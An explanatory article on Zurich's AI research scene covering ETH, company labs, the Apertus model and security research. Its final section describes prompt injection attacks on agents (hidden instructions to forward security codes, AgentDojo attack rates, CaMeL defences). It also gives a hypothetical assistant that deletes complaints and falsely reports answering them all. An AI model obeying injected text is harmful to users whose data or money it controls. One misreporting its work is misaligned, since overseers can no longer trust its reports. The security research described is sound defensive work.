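# Zurich as a centre of AI research: ETH, company laboratories, AI safety and public rules

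## What makes Zurich a research hub: ETH, company laboratories and the people who move between them

Zurich, Switzerland's largest city with just over 400,000 inhabitants, is one of Europe's main centres of artificial intelligence (AI) research. ETH Zurich, a federal technical university founded in 1855, trains many of the researchers; its sister university, EPFL, is in Lausanne. Google, Microsoft, IBM, Apple, Meta, Disney, OpenAI and Anthropic all have research or engineering offices in or near the city. Google (through its division Google DeepMind), OpenAI and Anthropic are frontier labs, companies that train the most capable AI models. Switzerland is not in the European Union, but the EU AI Act also binds suppliers outside the EU who serve its market.

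Writers often call Zurich an AI "hub", which can mean that the city trains researchers, that it employs them, or that people there decide which models to build and when to release them. A city can do some of these without the others. A university town may train researchers who all leave to work elsewhere, and a branch office may employ excellent researchers while a head office on another continent makes the decisions. In the modest sense, a research hub is a place where many researchers in a field train, work and change employers, whether or not anyone there makes decisions about the technology.

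Many of the claims that Zurich is a research hub come from Greater Zurich Area, an agency that recruits foreign companies to the region. A brochure from the agency calls the region a "global AI powerhouse" (Greater Zurich Area, 2026). In June 2026, *MIT Technology Review* ran an article about the number of large technology companies that do research in the city. The agency also supplied that article, which was labelled "Sponsored".

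Greater Zurich Area cites the Stanford AI Index 2026, a yearly statistical survey by Stanford University, which ranks Switzerland first in the world for AI researchers and inventors per head. Switzerland has 110.5 per 100,000 inhabitants, against 109.5 in Singapore, 80.6 in Sweden and 64.8 in the United States. The lead over Singapore is under one per cent, and the count covers the whole country, including Lausanne. A ranking per head also favours small countries. At these rates, Switzerland, with nine million inhabitants, has roughly 10,000 AI researchers and inventors, while the United States, with some 340 million, has about 220,000.

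### The university

ETH Zurich founded the ETH AI Center in 2020 to link AI research across its departments. Professors join as core or associate members, and the Center also appoints fellows. ELLIS, a European research network that the Center was about to join, reported in *New centre for AI research opens at ETH Zurich* that the core members at the start included 29 professors from seven departments. Andreas Krause, a professor of machine learning, became the Center's chairman. Alexander Ilic, an entrepreneur who had run the Swiss branch of the headset maker Magic Leap, became its executive director.

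The Center's reported membership grew quickly. By December 2021 it had around 102 professors from all 16 departments, according to ETH Foundation's *Researchers looking into AI* (2021). In a job advertisement of May 2026, the ETH AI Center (2026) listed over 120 professors and more than 1,500 associated doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers. Part of the early growth may reflect a change in who was counted, since the 29 were core members only and the later totals do not separate core from associate members. The office that supports this large network is small. In another advertisement, the ETH AI Center put the team that its head of operations would lead at just over 20 people.

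The Center trains people most directly through its fellowships. ETH Foundation's *Künstliche Intelligenz*, a fundraising page, presents grants for doctoral and postdoctoral researchers as one of the Center's main pillars. In December 2021 the programme supported 17 doctoral students and 8 postdocs, and private donors and a charitable foundation, the Heidi Ras Stiftung, paid for it. One doctoral student, Jakub Macina, studied how AI could make teaching more personal, and another, Jelena Trisovic, worked on computer vision for autonomous systems such as construction robots. Daniela Domeisen, one of the professors, was trying to predict heat waves weeks to months ahead.

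ETH therefore trains many AI researchers. It is harder to establish how the university connects with the company offices a few tram stops away, but one group of researchers makes a good test case.

### One team, four employers

In 2020 twelve researchers at Google introduced the Vision Transformer in the paper *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. Several of them worked in Zurich, including Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov, Xiaohua Zhai and Neil Houlsby. A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's language models. It processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer updates every token with information from all the others, using weights that the network learns to compute. Most image models of the time instead slid small filters across the picture, which builds in the assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together.

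The Google researchers asked whether a nearly unmodified transformer could handle pictures. Treating each pixel as a token would take too much computation. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 pixels, so comparing every token with every other would take about 2.5 billion comparisons per layer. The researchers instead cut the picture into 14 × 14 = 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels, which reduces the comparisons to 38,416. Each square holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers, because every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. The network turns those numbers into a single token and adds a marker for the square's position. The transformer then processes the 196 tokens much as it would a sentence of 196 words.

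The new model did somewhat worse than comparable filter-based networks when trained on about 1.3 million images, but matched or beat the best of them when trained on 300 million. Given enough data, the network learned what the older designs had built in. Once a picture is a row of tokens, a single model can also process pictures and text together. Models that do this are called multimodal, and every frontier lab wanted people who could build them.

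The team first changed employer without moving. Beyer and his colleagues belonged to Google Brain, one of Google's research divisions. In April 2023 Google merged Brain with DeepMind, the London laboratory it had bought in 2014, to form Google DeepMind. In his CV of July 2024, Beyer (2024) gave his workplace as "Google Brain/DeepMind Zürich" and said he co-led a multimodal research effort. His Google Research author page, *Lucas Beyer*, lists work from this period on PaLI-X, a model that captions images, answers questions about them and reads documents. Houlsby was a co-author.

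In its first technical report on Gemini, its main family of models, in December 2023, Google named PaLI, the predecessor of PaLI-X, among the earlier systems that inspired how Gemini takes in images. Beyer, Kolesnikov, Zhai and Houlsby were co-authors of PaLI. This is good evidence that methods from the Zurich group fed into Gemini, but weaker evidence about how much of Gemini was built in Zurich. The office has kept working on vision since. Robert Geirhos, a senior research scientist there, describes his subject as visual intelligence with video models such as Veo 3, Google's video generator.

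In December 2024 OpenAI hired Beyer, Kolesnikov and Zhai from Google DeepMind and announced a Zurich office built around them. Bluewin's *Technology Company behind ChatGPT opens office in Zurich* (2024) reported that the three would work in the city, and heise online's *OpenAI opens office in Switzerland* quoted the company as saying that multimodal AI was central to its plans. OpenAI told The Decoder, a technology news site, that the office would concentrate on multimodal research at first.

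The arrangement lasted less than seven months before all three left for Meta in June 2025. Beyer publicly confirmed the move, The Decoder (2025) reported, but denied that he had received a signing bonus of 100 million dollars, a sum that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had mentioned publicly. He added that he would stay in Zurich. According to OODA Loop's *Meta Poaches Three OpenAI Researchers*, a summary of press reports, an OpenAI spokeswoman also confirmed the departures, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, recruited the three for his "superintelligence" project.

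OpenAI's current work in Zurich is less clear. The research unit it announced in 2024 lost its three founders, though OpenAI may still have researchers there. *Forward Deployed Engineer*, an undated OpenAI advertisement for a post in Zurich, describes customer work rather than research. The engineer installs OpenAI's models at large customers, writes the software around them and travels up to half the time.

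Houlsby left Google DeepMind to lead Anthropic's new Zurich office. Within about two and a half years of the merger, four researchers who had co-written one Google paper had between them worked in Zurich for four companies: Google, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. In a research hub like this, people can change employers without leaving the city, as Beyer did twice.

The same history gives little evidence that companies make their major decisions in Zurich. Researchers there choose technical directions, as Beyer's role at Google suggests. But Google DeepMind has its head office in London and the other three companies have theirs in California, and OpenAI's Zurich unit lost its founders to a recruiting drive led from California. Even Greater Zurich Area, in an article meant to attract companies, acknowledges that Silicon Valley "remains unmatched in scale, venture capital, and frontier model development".

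### Anthropic's expansion

Among the frontier labs, Anthropic has drawn the most attention lately for its growth in Zurich. It confirmed its office there in February 2025, according to the Swiss trade magazine Netzwoche's *Anthropic mietet Büros für rund 150 Arbeitsplätze in Zürich* (2025, updated November 2026). The work there continues the line of research that began with the Vision Transformer. In an undated job advertisement, *Research Engineer / Research Scientist, Pre-training*, Anthropic describes a Zurich team that mainly gives language models the ability to work with images and other material besides text. Pre-training is the first and usually largest stage of building a model, in which it learns general patterns from a huge body of data. Anthropic also says in the advertisement that it works "as a single cohesive team" on a few large research efforts, so the Zurich group contributes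 part of a model that the whole company trains.

Anthropic's Zurich office is still small. Inside IT's *Anthropic mietet 150 Arbeitsplätze in Zürich* (2026), citing the newspaper *Tages-Anzeiger*, reported on 25 November that about 20 people on LinkedIn listed AI development jobs at Anthropic in Zurich. About half had joined in the previous six months. The count depends on what people put in their profiles and excludes sales and administrative staff.

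The same report describes a lease of about 2,500 square metres in the Fraumünsterpost, a former main post office of 1898 on the river Limmat. At the start of the month, the property consultancy Colliers had announced that it had let that much space in the building to an international technology company, which it did not name. *Tages-Anzeiger* identified the tenant as Anthropic, citing people familiar with the deal. Seyfferth (2026), in *Anthropic mietet in Zürich 2.500 Quadratmeter Bürofläche*, credits Bloomberg for the story. Anthropic declined to comment to *Tages-Anzeiger*, and as of 25 November nobody had officially confirmed the tenant. The report is probably right, because the reported size matches the Colliers announcement and several outlets carry the story, but it relies on anonymous sources.

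The space would hold about 150 desks, seven times the number of developers on LinkedIn, and should be ready in the first half of 2027. According to Netzwoche, the 150 is property experts' estimate of what fits into the rooms, and how many people Anthropic wants to employ there is unknown. The tabloid *Blick* overstated this as a plan by Anthropic to create 150 *Arbeitsplätze*, a German word that means both desks and jobs.

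*Mit diesen Megalöhnen lockt KI-Riese Anthropic in Zürich* (Benn, 2026) reports that in spring 2026 Anthropic advertised Zurich posts for AI engineers and researchers at 280,000 to 680,000 francs a year. Its current Zurich advertisements give no figures. Benn compares the range with an average of about 113,600 francs for an AI engineer in Switzerland, taken from the job site Swissdevjobs. The top of the range is almost six times that average, but the bottom, about two and a half times the average, is perhaps the fairer guide, because the comparison sets the best-paid specialists against a whole profession. The advertised salaries also do not fit well with Greater Zurich Area's assurance that Swiss salaries are "a fraction of those in Silicon Valley". Benn found Anthropic offering a developer without management duties in New York the equivalent of 254,000 to 321,000 francs. The posts may differ,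 but Zurich does not look cheaper for the company.

Anthropic wants more from Switzerland than research. Bilanz's *So will Anthropic die Schweiz erobern* (2026) describes a growing Swiss network of "ambassadors", researchers and a subsidiary of Swisscom, the national telecoms company. It also reports that lawyers and technology chiefs joined researchers and founders at a June event in Zurich about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

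### The other laboratories

The remaining companies mostly work on narrower problems than the frontier labs, and several were in the region long before those labs arrived. IBM Research has run a laboratory in Rüschlikon, just south of the city, since the 1960s. Its head, Alessandro Curioni, told the ETH Foundation in 2021 that trust in AI rests on fairness, transparency, explainability and privacy. The laboratory also researches computing hardware. Disney Research works with ETH on film technology, such as digital faces and software that makes an actor look older or younger.

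Microsoft's Zurich laboratory studies spatial AI, computer vision that lets a headset or a robot map a room and locate itself in it. Meta has done related work in the city for years, tracking the wearer's position for its headsets, and in 2025 it hired Beyer, Kolesnikov and Zhai. Apple built up a computer vision laboratory in Zurich after buying two local start-ups, one in facial motion capture and one in image recognition. Greater Zurich Area's *OpenAI opens subsidiary in Zurich* cites a 2024 *Financial Times* report that Apple had hired several AI specialists from Google for a "secret European lab" there. Inside IT notes that Apple and Meta have both recently taken new offices in the city.

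### Do the companies drain ETH or keep its graduates in the country?

In October 2026 the *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* (NZZ) described American companies' hiring of Swiss-trained AI researchers as a brain drain. Netzwoche's *Big Tech buhlt um die besten KI-Talente der Schweiz* (2026) summarises the argument that ETH and EPFL give Switzerland the world's highest density of well-trained AI experts, but that many of them join companies such as Google or IBM, in Switzerland or the United States, when they could be building Swiss technology.

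Krause, who leads the ETH AI Center, agrees with much of this. He told the NZZ that a large share of the Center's graduates move to big technology companies, and he considers this a problem for Switzerland's digital sovereignty, meaning its ability to run and control the digital systems it depends on. His view deserves weight because he knows these graduates and because it is unfavourable to one of the Center's donors. Google gave the Center 500,000 francs in 2026, according to the NZZ, and also provided money and mentors for three ETH doctoral researchers. Google also finds recruits at hackathons through a student developer club in Zurich.

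The opposing argument is that the companies give people a reason to stay. Greater Zurich Area points out that Google engineers teach at ETH and says, without giving figures, that talent "rarely leaves the ecosystem". It also says that former employees of Google Switzerland have founded about 210 companies in two decades, with about 2,600 jobs in total. That is a respectable average of around twelve jobs per company, but it has hardly transformed the economy.

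Nobody has the numbers to settle this dispute. The NZZ notes that there is no exact count of how many graduates join the large technology companies, let alone how many do so in Zurich and how many in California. The two sides also disagree about what counts as a loss, though both describe the facts accurately. The agency considers an ETH graduate at Anthropic's Zurich office to have stayed, because she pays taxes in Switzerland, might teach a course at ETH and might one day found a company. Someone worried about sovereignty sees the same graduate working on a model that an American company owns.

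Part of the Vision Transformer group came to Zurich from abroad, which also complicates the complaint. Beyer grew up in Belgium and earned his doctorate in Aachen. Geirhos, who works on video models in the same Google office, earned his in Tübingen. The companies bring researchers into the city as well as hiring them from ETH, and a fair account of gains and losses would count both.

High pay weakens the retention argument, however. A researcher who earns 280,000 francs or more in Zurich has stayed in the country, but start-ups and university projects that need the same skills will struggle to match that salary. For Swiss institutions that want to build their own models, a competitor in Zurich can be as much of a problem as one in San Francisco. ETH Zurich and EPFL have nevertheless built a language model, Apertus, and in that project the decisions about what to train and publish are made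 in Switzerland.

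## Apertus: what a fully open model is and what it achieves

Apertus is a family of language models that ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) first released in September 2025. The name is Latin for "open", a word that AI developers use loosely. Anthropic's Claude and most of OpenAI's GPT models are closed: customers can send them requests but cannot download them. Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen are open-weight models. Anyone can download their weights, the billions of numbers adjusted during training, and run the models or train them further, but the training data and code may stay secret. A fully open model comes with its weights, training code, documentation and either the training data or the means to rebuild that data. Apertus is fully open, as is OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle.

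The project's website, titled Swiss AI Initiative's *Fully Open Foundation Model for Sovereign AI*, links openness to sovereignty, but the two are separate. Sovereignty here means being able to run and change a model without a foreign supplier, and open weights already provide most of that. A Swiss office that has downloaded Llama can run it on its own computers, and Meta cannot switch it off. Full openness also lets users check the training data and rebuild the model. Apertus still relies on foreign suppliers, since it runs on American Nvidia chips and its tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, is adapted from one by the French company Mistral.

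### A joint project, trained in Lugano

Apertus is only partly a Zurich project. The Swiss AI Initiative, a joint programme of ETH Zurich and EPFL with CSCS, develops it. Imanol Schlag of ETH Zurich leads the work with Antoine Bosselut and Martin Jaggi of EPFL. The technical report on version 1, *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), lists a core team of 17. Eleven list only EPFL as their affiliation, three list only ETH Zurich and three list both. The advisers include Andreas Krause and Alexander Ilic of the ETH AI Center, the ETH security researcher Florian Tramèr and two members of the law firm Vischer. Training took place in Lugano on CSCS's Alps supercomputer.

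The consortium is publicly funded, and CSCS contributes computing time through a grant. The main training run of the larger model took about 6 million hours of computing on GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation, which would cost 12 million dollars at an assumed rental price of two dollars per GPU-hour. The run used up to 4,096 of the 10,752 GPUs on Alps, which other Swiss scientists also need. Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads the Apertus community, acknowledged in Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* that people disagree about this use of public computers. Swisscom, the initiative's strategic partner, announced at the launch that it would offer Apertus on its own AI platform (Swisscom, 2025).

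### Training version 1

Version 1 comes in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The team trained both on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages, with about 40 per cent of the data in languages other than English. It began with general web text and a little code and mathematics. As training went on, it raised the share of code and mathematics and filtered the text more strictly. It had planned to stop at 9 trillion tokens, but its training schedule allowed it to continue. The team also tried less precise arithmetic, which made training about 26 per cent faster, but after some 300 billion tokens the model's predictions suddenly worsened, and the team went back to an earlier copy.

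The figure of 1,811 languages is a poor guide to how many Apertus handles well, since many of them have very little text on the web. The team used examples in 149 languages for post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and tested the model in 94. For Romansh, Switzerland's fourth national language, which has about 60,000 speakers, the team assembled 46,923 training examples in its six written varieties. Apertus then translated between Romansh and German better than Llama 3.3, an open-weight model of the same size.

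### Applying opt-outs to old web pages

Website owners can block crawlers, the programs that copy web pages in bulk, through a file called robots.txt. Many owners blocked AI crawlers only after earlier crawls had copied their pages. Developers who respect robots.txt usually check it only when they crawl, so if a newspaper blocked OpenAI's crawler in 2024, they could still train on its articles from a 2016 crawl.

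The Apertus team applied websites' opt-outs from AI crawling retroactively. It fetched the January 2025 robots.txt files of the million English-language domains and the million domains in other languages that contributed the most text. If a site blocked any one of a list of AI crawlers, the team deleted its pages from every crawl since 2013. Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that this removed about 8 per cent of the English tokens and 4 per cent of the tokens in other languages.

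The method has gaps. When the team could not reach a site's robots.txt file, it treated the site's text as usable. Because a robots.txt file covers a website rather than a particular text, an article its publisher had withdrawn could also stay in the data through a copy on another site.

### The Goldfish objective

A model can also cause problems by reproducing its training data, which may be under copyright or contain personal details. In ordinary training, the model assigns a probability P to the token that actually comes next at each position in a text. The loss is the average of −log P over all positions, and training adjusts the parameters to reduce it. If the model is trained on the same passage often enough, every P in that passage can get close to 1, and the model can then reproduce it word for word.

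The Goldfish objective leaves some tokens out of that average. They still serve as context for later tokens, but the model isn't trained to predict them. The Apertus team left out 2 per cent, or one token in 50, which is an average of ten in a passage of 500 tokens (about 370 words). To recite the passage, the model has to predict all ten correctly from general patterns in language. With a 50 per cent chance on each, it would succeed once in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 attempts. With a 90 per cent chance on each, it would succeed about 35 per cent of the time, so the method protects predictable text less well.

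The gaps also have to fall in the same places each time a passage appears. If the team chose them at random each time, training on the passage 128 times would almost certainly cover every token. A fixed calculation on the 50 preceding tokens therefore determines whether a token is left out.

To test the method, the team planted passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of old books, in the training data between 1 and 128 times each. It then gave the trained models the beginning of each passage and compared their continuations with the original using ROUGE-L, which measures the share of the original that reappears in the same order. When choosing words with the usual degree of randomness, the 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.175 on passages it had never seen and 0.180 on those seen 128 times. Any two English texts share some words in the same order, so both scores indicate almost no recitation.

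Only 22 of the 10,672 planted passages scored 0.7 or higher, all from works such as the Bible, Shakespeare's plays and the US Constitution. The web has many copies of these works with slightly different line breaks. A single changed token alters the calculation, so a word missing from one copy is present in another. These works are out of copyright, but a popular song lyric or a widely reprinted news story would presumably score high for the same reason.

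### Swiss values, judged by a Chinese model

The team wrote the Swiss AI Charter for questions on which people disagree for moral or political reasons. Its 11 articles draw on Swiss traditions of neutrality and consensus and cover topics such as preventing harm, resolving value conflicts and keeping humans in control.

The team used a second model, Qwen3-32B, to apply the Charter in training Apertus. Qwen first sorted the prompts in an existing collection into controversial and uncontroversial ones. On a test set, the sorting method agreed with human labels 73 per cent of the time, though the humans were unanimous on only 52 per cent of the items. Adding prompts from two other collections brought the controversial group to about 73,000. The team then gathered answers to each controversial prompt from several models, including ten from Apertus. Given the whole Charter with each answer, Qwen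 scored it from 1 to 9, then compared the five best answers in pairs. An answer's reward was the share of Apertus's ten answers that it equalled or beat, so equalling or beating eight of them earned 0.8. Training then made Apertus more likely to give answers with high rewards.

The team also asked 163 Swiss residents whether chatbots should follow each article. Of the non-neutral answers, 97.3 per cent were favourable. That is weak evidence of specifically Swiss values, since few people anywhere would object to clear, accurate answers or to preventing harm. The choice of judge also makes the result less open. Anyone can read the Charter, but the team used an open-weight model from Alibaba, whose training data are secret, to interpret it in each case.

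### Computing power and the EU threshold

As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to correct it. For the larger Apertus model, with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, this gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate 6.74 × 10²⁴, which is 7 per cent more. The rule leaves out the work of comparing tokens with one another, which adds roughly that much for a model with Apertus's dimensions.

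The EU AI Act applies to Apertus because people in the EU can use it. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and developers of such models have extra duties, including assessing risks and reporting incidents. Training Apertus took about two thirds of that amount. By a common rule of thumb, a model with 70 billion parameters would cross the threshold at about 24 trillion training tokens, so a larger successor could easily cross it.

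Developers of models below the threshold must still publish a summary of their training data. AIAL's *Apertus v1.5* (2026), an outside evaluation, scored the summary for the current version. It gave the document itself 87 per cent for transparency, but the general information in it only 48 per cent for clarity.

### How good is it?

Hernández-Cano and colleagues compared the finished assistants with other models. The table gives some of their results, in per cent, for the larger Apertus, another fully open model less than half its size, and two open-weight models of similar size.

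| Test | Apertus 70B | OLMo 2 32B (fully open) | Llama 3.3 70B (open-weight) | Qwen 2.5 72B (open-weight) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 69.6 | 77.9 | 87.5 | 86.6 |
| Regional knowledge, 44 languages (INCLUDE) | 58.2 | 52.9 | 71.9 | 70.0 |
| Knowledge of Switzerland (SwitzerlandQA) | 67.2 | 62.2 | 74.3 | 70.0 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 77.6 | 88.2 | 94.8 | 88.6 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 30.8 | 44.3 | 60.3 | 67.8 |
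| Programming (MBPP) | 47.0 | 41.8 | 75.6 | 74.6 |

Apertus leads OLMo on languages and regional knowledge, the areas its makers set out to improve. The open-weight models score higher than Apertus in every row of the table, even on questions about Switzerland, and by a wide margin in mathematics and programming.

Openness explains part of this gap. When the team removed data with unsuitable licences from one set of post-training examples, the average over 13 tests fell from 44.3 to 41.7 per cent, mostly because of a sharp drop on one version of MMLU. But OLMo is also fully open, and it does much better in mathematics with fewer parameters. The team points to reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, a method that rewards a model for correct solutions. Most competitors had been trained this way and Apertus had not, so at least some of the gap came from unfinished training.

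Ibrahim (2025) reported in *Swiss AI shows bias despite transparency efforts* that Apertus, though fully open, reproduces biases already present in large commercial systems.

### Versions 1.5 and Mini

In June 2026 the team released Apertus Mini, a set of 16 small models for modest hardware. Lavrovsky (2026) lists sizes of 0.5, 1.5 and 4 billion parameters. The team made them by distillation, in which a small model is trained to imitate a large one, and by quantization, which stores the parameters less precisely to save memory.

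Apertus 1.5 followed on 24 July. The team trained the existing large model on 2 trillion more tokens and the small one on 4 trillion more. According to the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus v1.5 8B*, the models now accept images and audio and have an optional thinking mode, in which they reason before answering. They can also read up to 262,144 tokens at once, four times as many as before. Thinking mode does not yet work with tools such as a search engine, which limits the models' use in agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps. To download the weights, users must log in, share their contact details and accept a usage policy.

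Swissinfo reports that the team's roadmap schedules Apertus 2.0 for 2027. Public AI, which hosts Apertus internationally, promised it in "months, not years" in its announcement *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026).

### The ZüriCityGPT test

A trial in Zurich gives some idea of how Apertus 1.5 performs in practice. The digital agency Liip runs ZüriCityGPT, a chatbot that answers questions about the city by searching the city's website for relevant passages and having a language model write an answer from them. Liip runs one version with an OpenAI model and another with Apertus. On 7 August 2026, Liip (2026) put the same 20 questions to both, and software scored the answers from 1 to 6.

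Apertus 1.5 averaged 4.70 across 20 questions, up from 4.40 for version 1. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in its OpenAI family, averaged 5.15. Luna won six questions, Apertus won two, and they tied on twelve. Liip concluded that the quality is equivalent on most questions, but with so few questions, a single answer can noticeably change the averages. When asked in German who it was, Luna scored 1 and Apertus scored 6. Without that question, Luna's lead grows from 0.45 to 0.74.

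Answers to real users form a larger sample, though the two versions received different questions. Liip's software rated 59 per cent of 287 Apertus answers as good, against 87 per cent of 216 Luna answers. On faithfulness, which measures how well an answer sticks to the passages supplied, Apertus scored 0.56 and Luna 0.84.

The chatbots in this comparison differ in more than their language models. The Apertus version uses a different search component and receives 16,000 tokens of source text per question instead of 32,000, because Apertus costs Liip about four times as much per token. Apertus scored 6 when asked in German how old Zurich is, but 2 when asked in English, probably because the search failed to match an English question to German pages. When asked for the mayor, version 1 had named the previous one. Version 1.5 also failed to answer, but it did better by replying that the name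 was not in the material it had received. Luna's lead still matters to a city choosing a chatbot, because the city buys the whole system, but Apertus itself is probably less far behind than the test suggests.

### A product or a foundation?

Soon after the launch, some users called Apertus "unusable". Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a company in Ticino that builds on Apertus, told Swissinfo that version 1 was about two years behind the best American models when it appeared. His colleague Damiano Binaghi considers version 1.5 much improved but still behind other open-weight models when used as an agent. Liip has not used Apertus for any client.

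The team replies that this is the wrong test. In EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026), Schlag says the aim is to provide trustworthy AI that organisations can build on, not to compete with companies' frontier models. Lavrovsky likewise calls Apertus a foundation for others to adapt. He counts more than four million downloads, at least 70 outside deployments and over a hundred derived models. The download count is the least informative of these figures, since many people download a model and never use it.

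Describing Apertus as a foundation that anyone can adapt is a good reply to a comparison with ChatGPT, but a weaker one to a comparison with Llama or Qwen. Anyone can adapt those models too, and they score higher on most tests. Apertus has to offer something they lack, and it does so more in some of its known uses than in others.

The Canton of Ticino uses an adapted Apertus to translate official documents, including the migration office's files on individuals. Running the model in-house keeps those files away from commercial providers, but the canton could do this with any open-weight model. The argument for choosing Apertus over other open-weight models depends on how well it handles Switzerland's national languages. Artificialy, which earns money from Apertus, says its own tests show that it handles them well.

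Research projects have a stronger reason to choose Apertus when they need to inspect how a model was trained, which Llama and Qwen do not fully allow, however well they perform. AI Singapore adapted Apertus for one version of SEA-LION, its family of models for Southeast Asian languages, because its researchers need to know exactly what data a model learned from. EPFL used it as one of the base models for MeditronFO, a framework for building medical models that lets outsiders inspect every stage.

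The team is also trying to learn more from ordinary use. Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the team agreed with the Swiss company Proton that users of Proton's assistant, Lumo, can choose to share feedback with the researchers. A university project has few customers who could provide the kind of feedback that commercial developers collect every day.

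## Security, legal compliance and safety: three kinds of work on AI risk

Work on AI risk in Zurich falls into three fields. Security researchers ask whether an outsider can make an AI system misbehave. Compliance researchers ask whether the system meets a legal standard. People who work on alignment and safety ask whether it pursues the aims its developers or users intend, without causing serious harm.

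An email assistant can pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose it reads a company's inbox and answers customers. A stranger sends a message that tells the assistant, in white text on a white background, to forward the latest security code to an outside address. If the assistant does so, it fails on security, even if it correctly tells every customer that an AI is writing. Suppose engineers fix that weakness, and the company then tells the assistant to clear all open complaints by evening. It deletes half of them and reports that it has answered every one. No outsider was involved, so this is a failure of alignment. Another assistant might resist every attack and do its work faithfully, yet break EU law because it never tells customers that they are dealing with a machine.

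### SPY Lab and prompt injection

Florian Tramèr, who also advised the Apertus team, leads the Secure and Private AI (SPY) Lab at ETH. He earned his doctorate at Stanford and then spent a year at Google Brain, according to Foresight Institute's *Florian Tramer*. The lab describes its approach as adversarial, meaning that its researchers design attacks that reveal a system's worst-case behaviour and use what they learn to make it safer.

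The hidden sentence in the email is a prompt injection, which is text written to make an AI system that reads it follow an outsider's instructions. It works because a language model receives both the user's request and the stranger's email as text and cannot reliably tell instructions from material to process. A chatbot that follows an injection may only write something silly, but an agent with access to email or a bank account can carry out the instructions.

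*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a test environment for such agents, built at ETH with the start-up Invariant Labs. It simulates four workplaces filled with invented emails, calendars, web pages and bank statements. Each workplace has a list of tasks a user might set, such as paying a bill, and a list of goals an attacker might have, such as sending money to the attacker's account. Pairing every user task with every attacker goal in the same workplace gives 629 attack cases.

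| Workplace | Tools | User tasks | Attacker goals | Attack cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office (email, calendar, files) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (team chat and web) | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel booking | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 74 | 97 | 27 | 629 |

AgentDojo has three measures. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody attacks it. Utility under attack is the share of attack cases in which it completes the user's task without doing anything harmful. The targeted attack success rate is the share in which the attacker achieves their goal. Ordinary code checks the outcome, for instance whether money has left the account. The researchers avoided using a second language model as judge because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too.

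Their most effective single attack was a polite note, addressed to the model by name and signed with the user's name, saying that another task had to come first. It succeeded in 47.7 per cent of cases against GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models. The rate fell only slightly, to 45.8 per cent, when the note left out both names, but it halved when the note got the user's name wrong. In the Slack workplace, where attackers controlled much of what the agent read, the rate was 92 per cent. More capable models were generally easier to exploit, probably because weaker ones often failed at the attacker's task too.

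The best of the simple defences was a tool filter. Before the agent reads any outside material, it picks the tools that the task needs and gives up the rest. An agent that only has to summarise emails keeps the tool for reading them but not the one for sending them, so an injected order to forward a security code has no effect. The filter cut the attacks' success rate to 7.5 per cent. It cannot help when the user's task and the attacker's need the same tools, as they did in 17 per cent of cases. An assistant that answers customers by email, for example, must keep the tool for sending it.

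Debenedetti and colleagues also warned against reading too much into such figures, since a defence can easily stop one known attack. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) defines an adaptive attacker as one who knows the defence and can keep revising the attack. Defences tested only on fixed attacks have often failed against adaptive ones.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

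*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, published in 2025 by Debenedetti, Tramèr and colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind, describes CaMeL, which takes the idea of the tool filter much further. CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted and anything an outsider could have written, such as emails, web pages and files, as untrusted. Untrusted text never influences which steps the agent takes.

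Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Anna the invoice she requested in her last email. One model receives this request, but not the email, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that finds Anna's last email, extracts the name of the invoice, fetches that file and sends it to Anna. Ordinary software runs the program. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and extracts the name. A hidden instruction in the email may alter the second model's output, but that output can only be a file name, and the program still sends one file to Anna.

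Emailing the wrong file could also do damage if it contained everyone's salaries. CaMeL therefore labels each piece of data with where it came from and who may see it, and checks these labels against a set of rules before using any tool. If Anna is not allowed to see the salary file, a suitable rule blocks the email.

CaMeL solved 77 per cent of AgentDojo's tasks with a security guarantee, while an undefended system solved 84 per cent. The difference is seven percentage points, or about one in twelve of the tasks that the undefended system can do. That reduction seems acceptable for a company whose assistant handles money or private files. The guarantee comes from the system's design, so it also holds against more cunning injections. However, it depends on good rules, and it does not cover a kind of attack that Debenedetti and colleagues had already described in the AgentDojo paper. If a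 user asks for a hotel recommendation, a hotel can hide text in its listing that makes the model recommend it, so the user gets bad advice even though the agent takes no forbidden step.

CaMeL also needs a model that can write correct programs. In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) tested CaMeL and several other defences on 15 open-weight models, 13 of which had between 1.7 and 12 billion parameters. With the worst model, CaMeL's programs failed to run in 68 per cent of attempts. CaMeL also used roughly 95,000 tokens per task, against 17,100 for the rival system they propose. An office that runs a small model in-house, such as the 8-billion-parameter Apertus, may therefore lose far more than seven points by using CaMeL. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes another difficulty for companies: Python is so flexible that it is hard to check in advance where a program will send its data.

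### Language models as attackers

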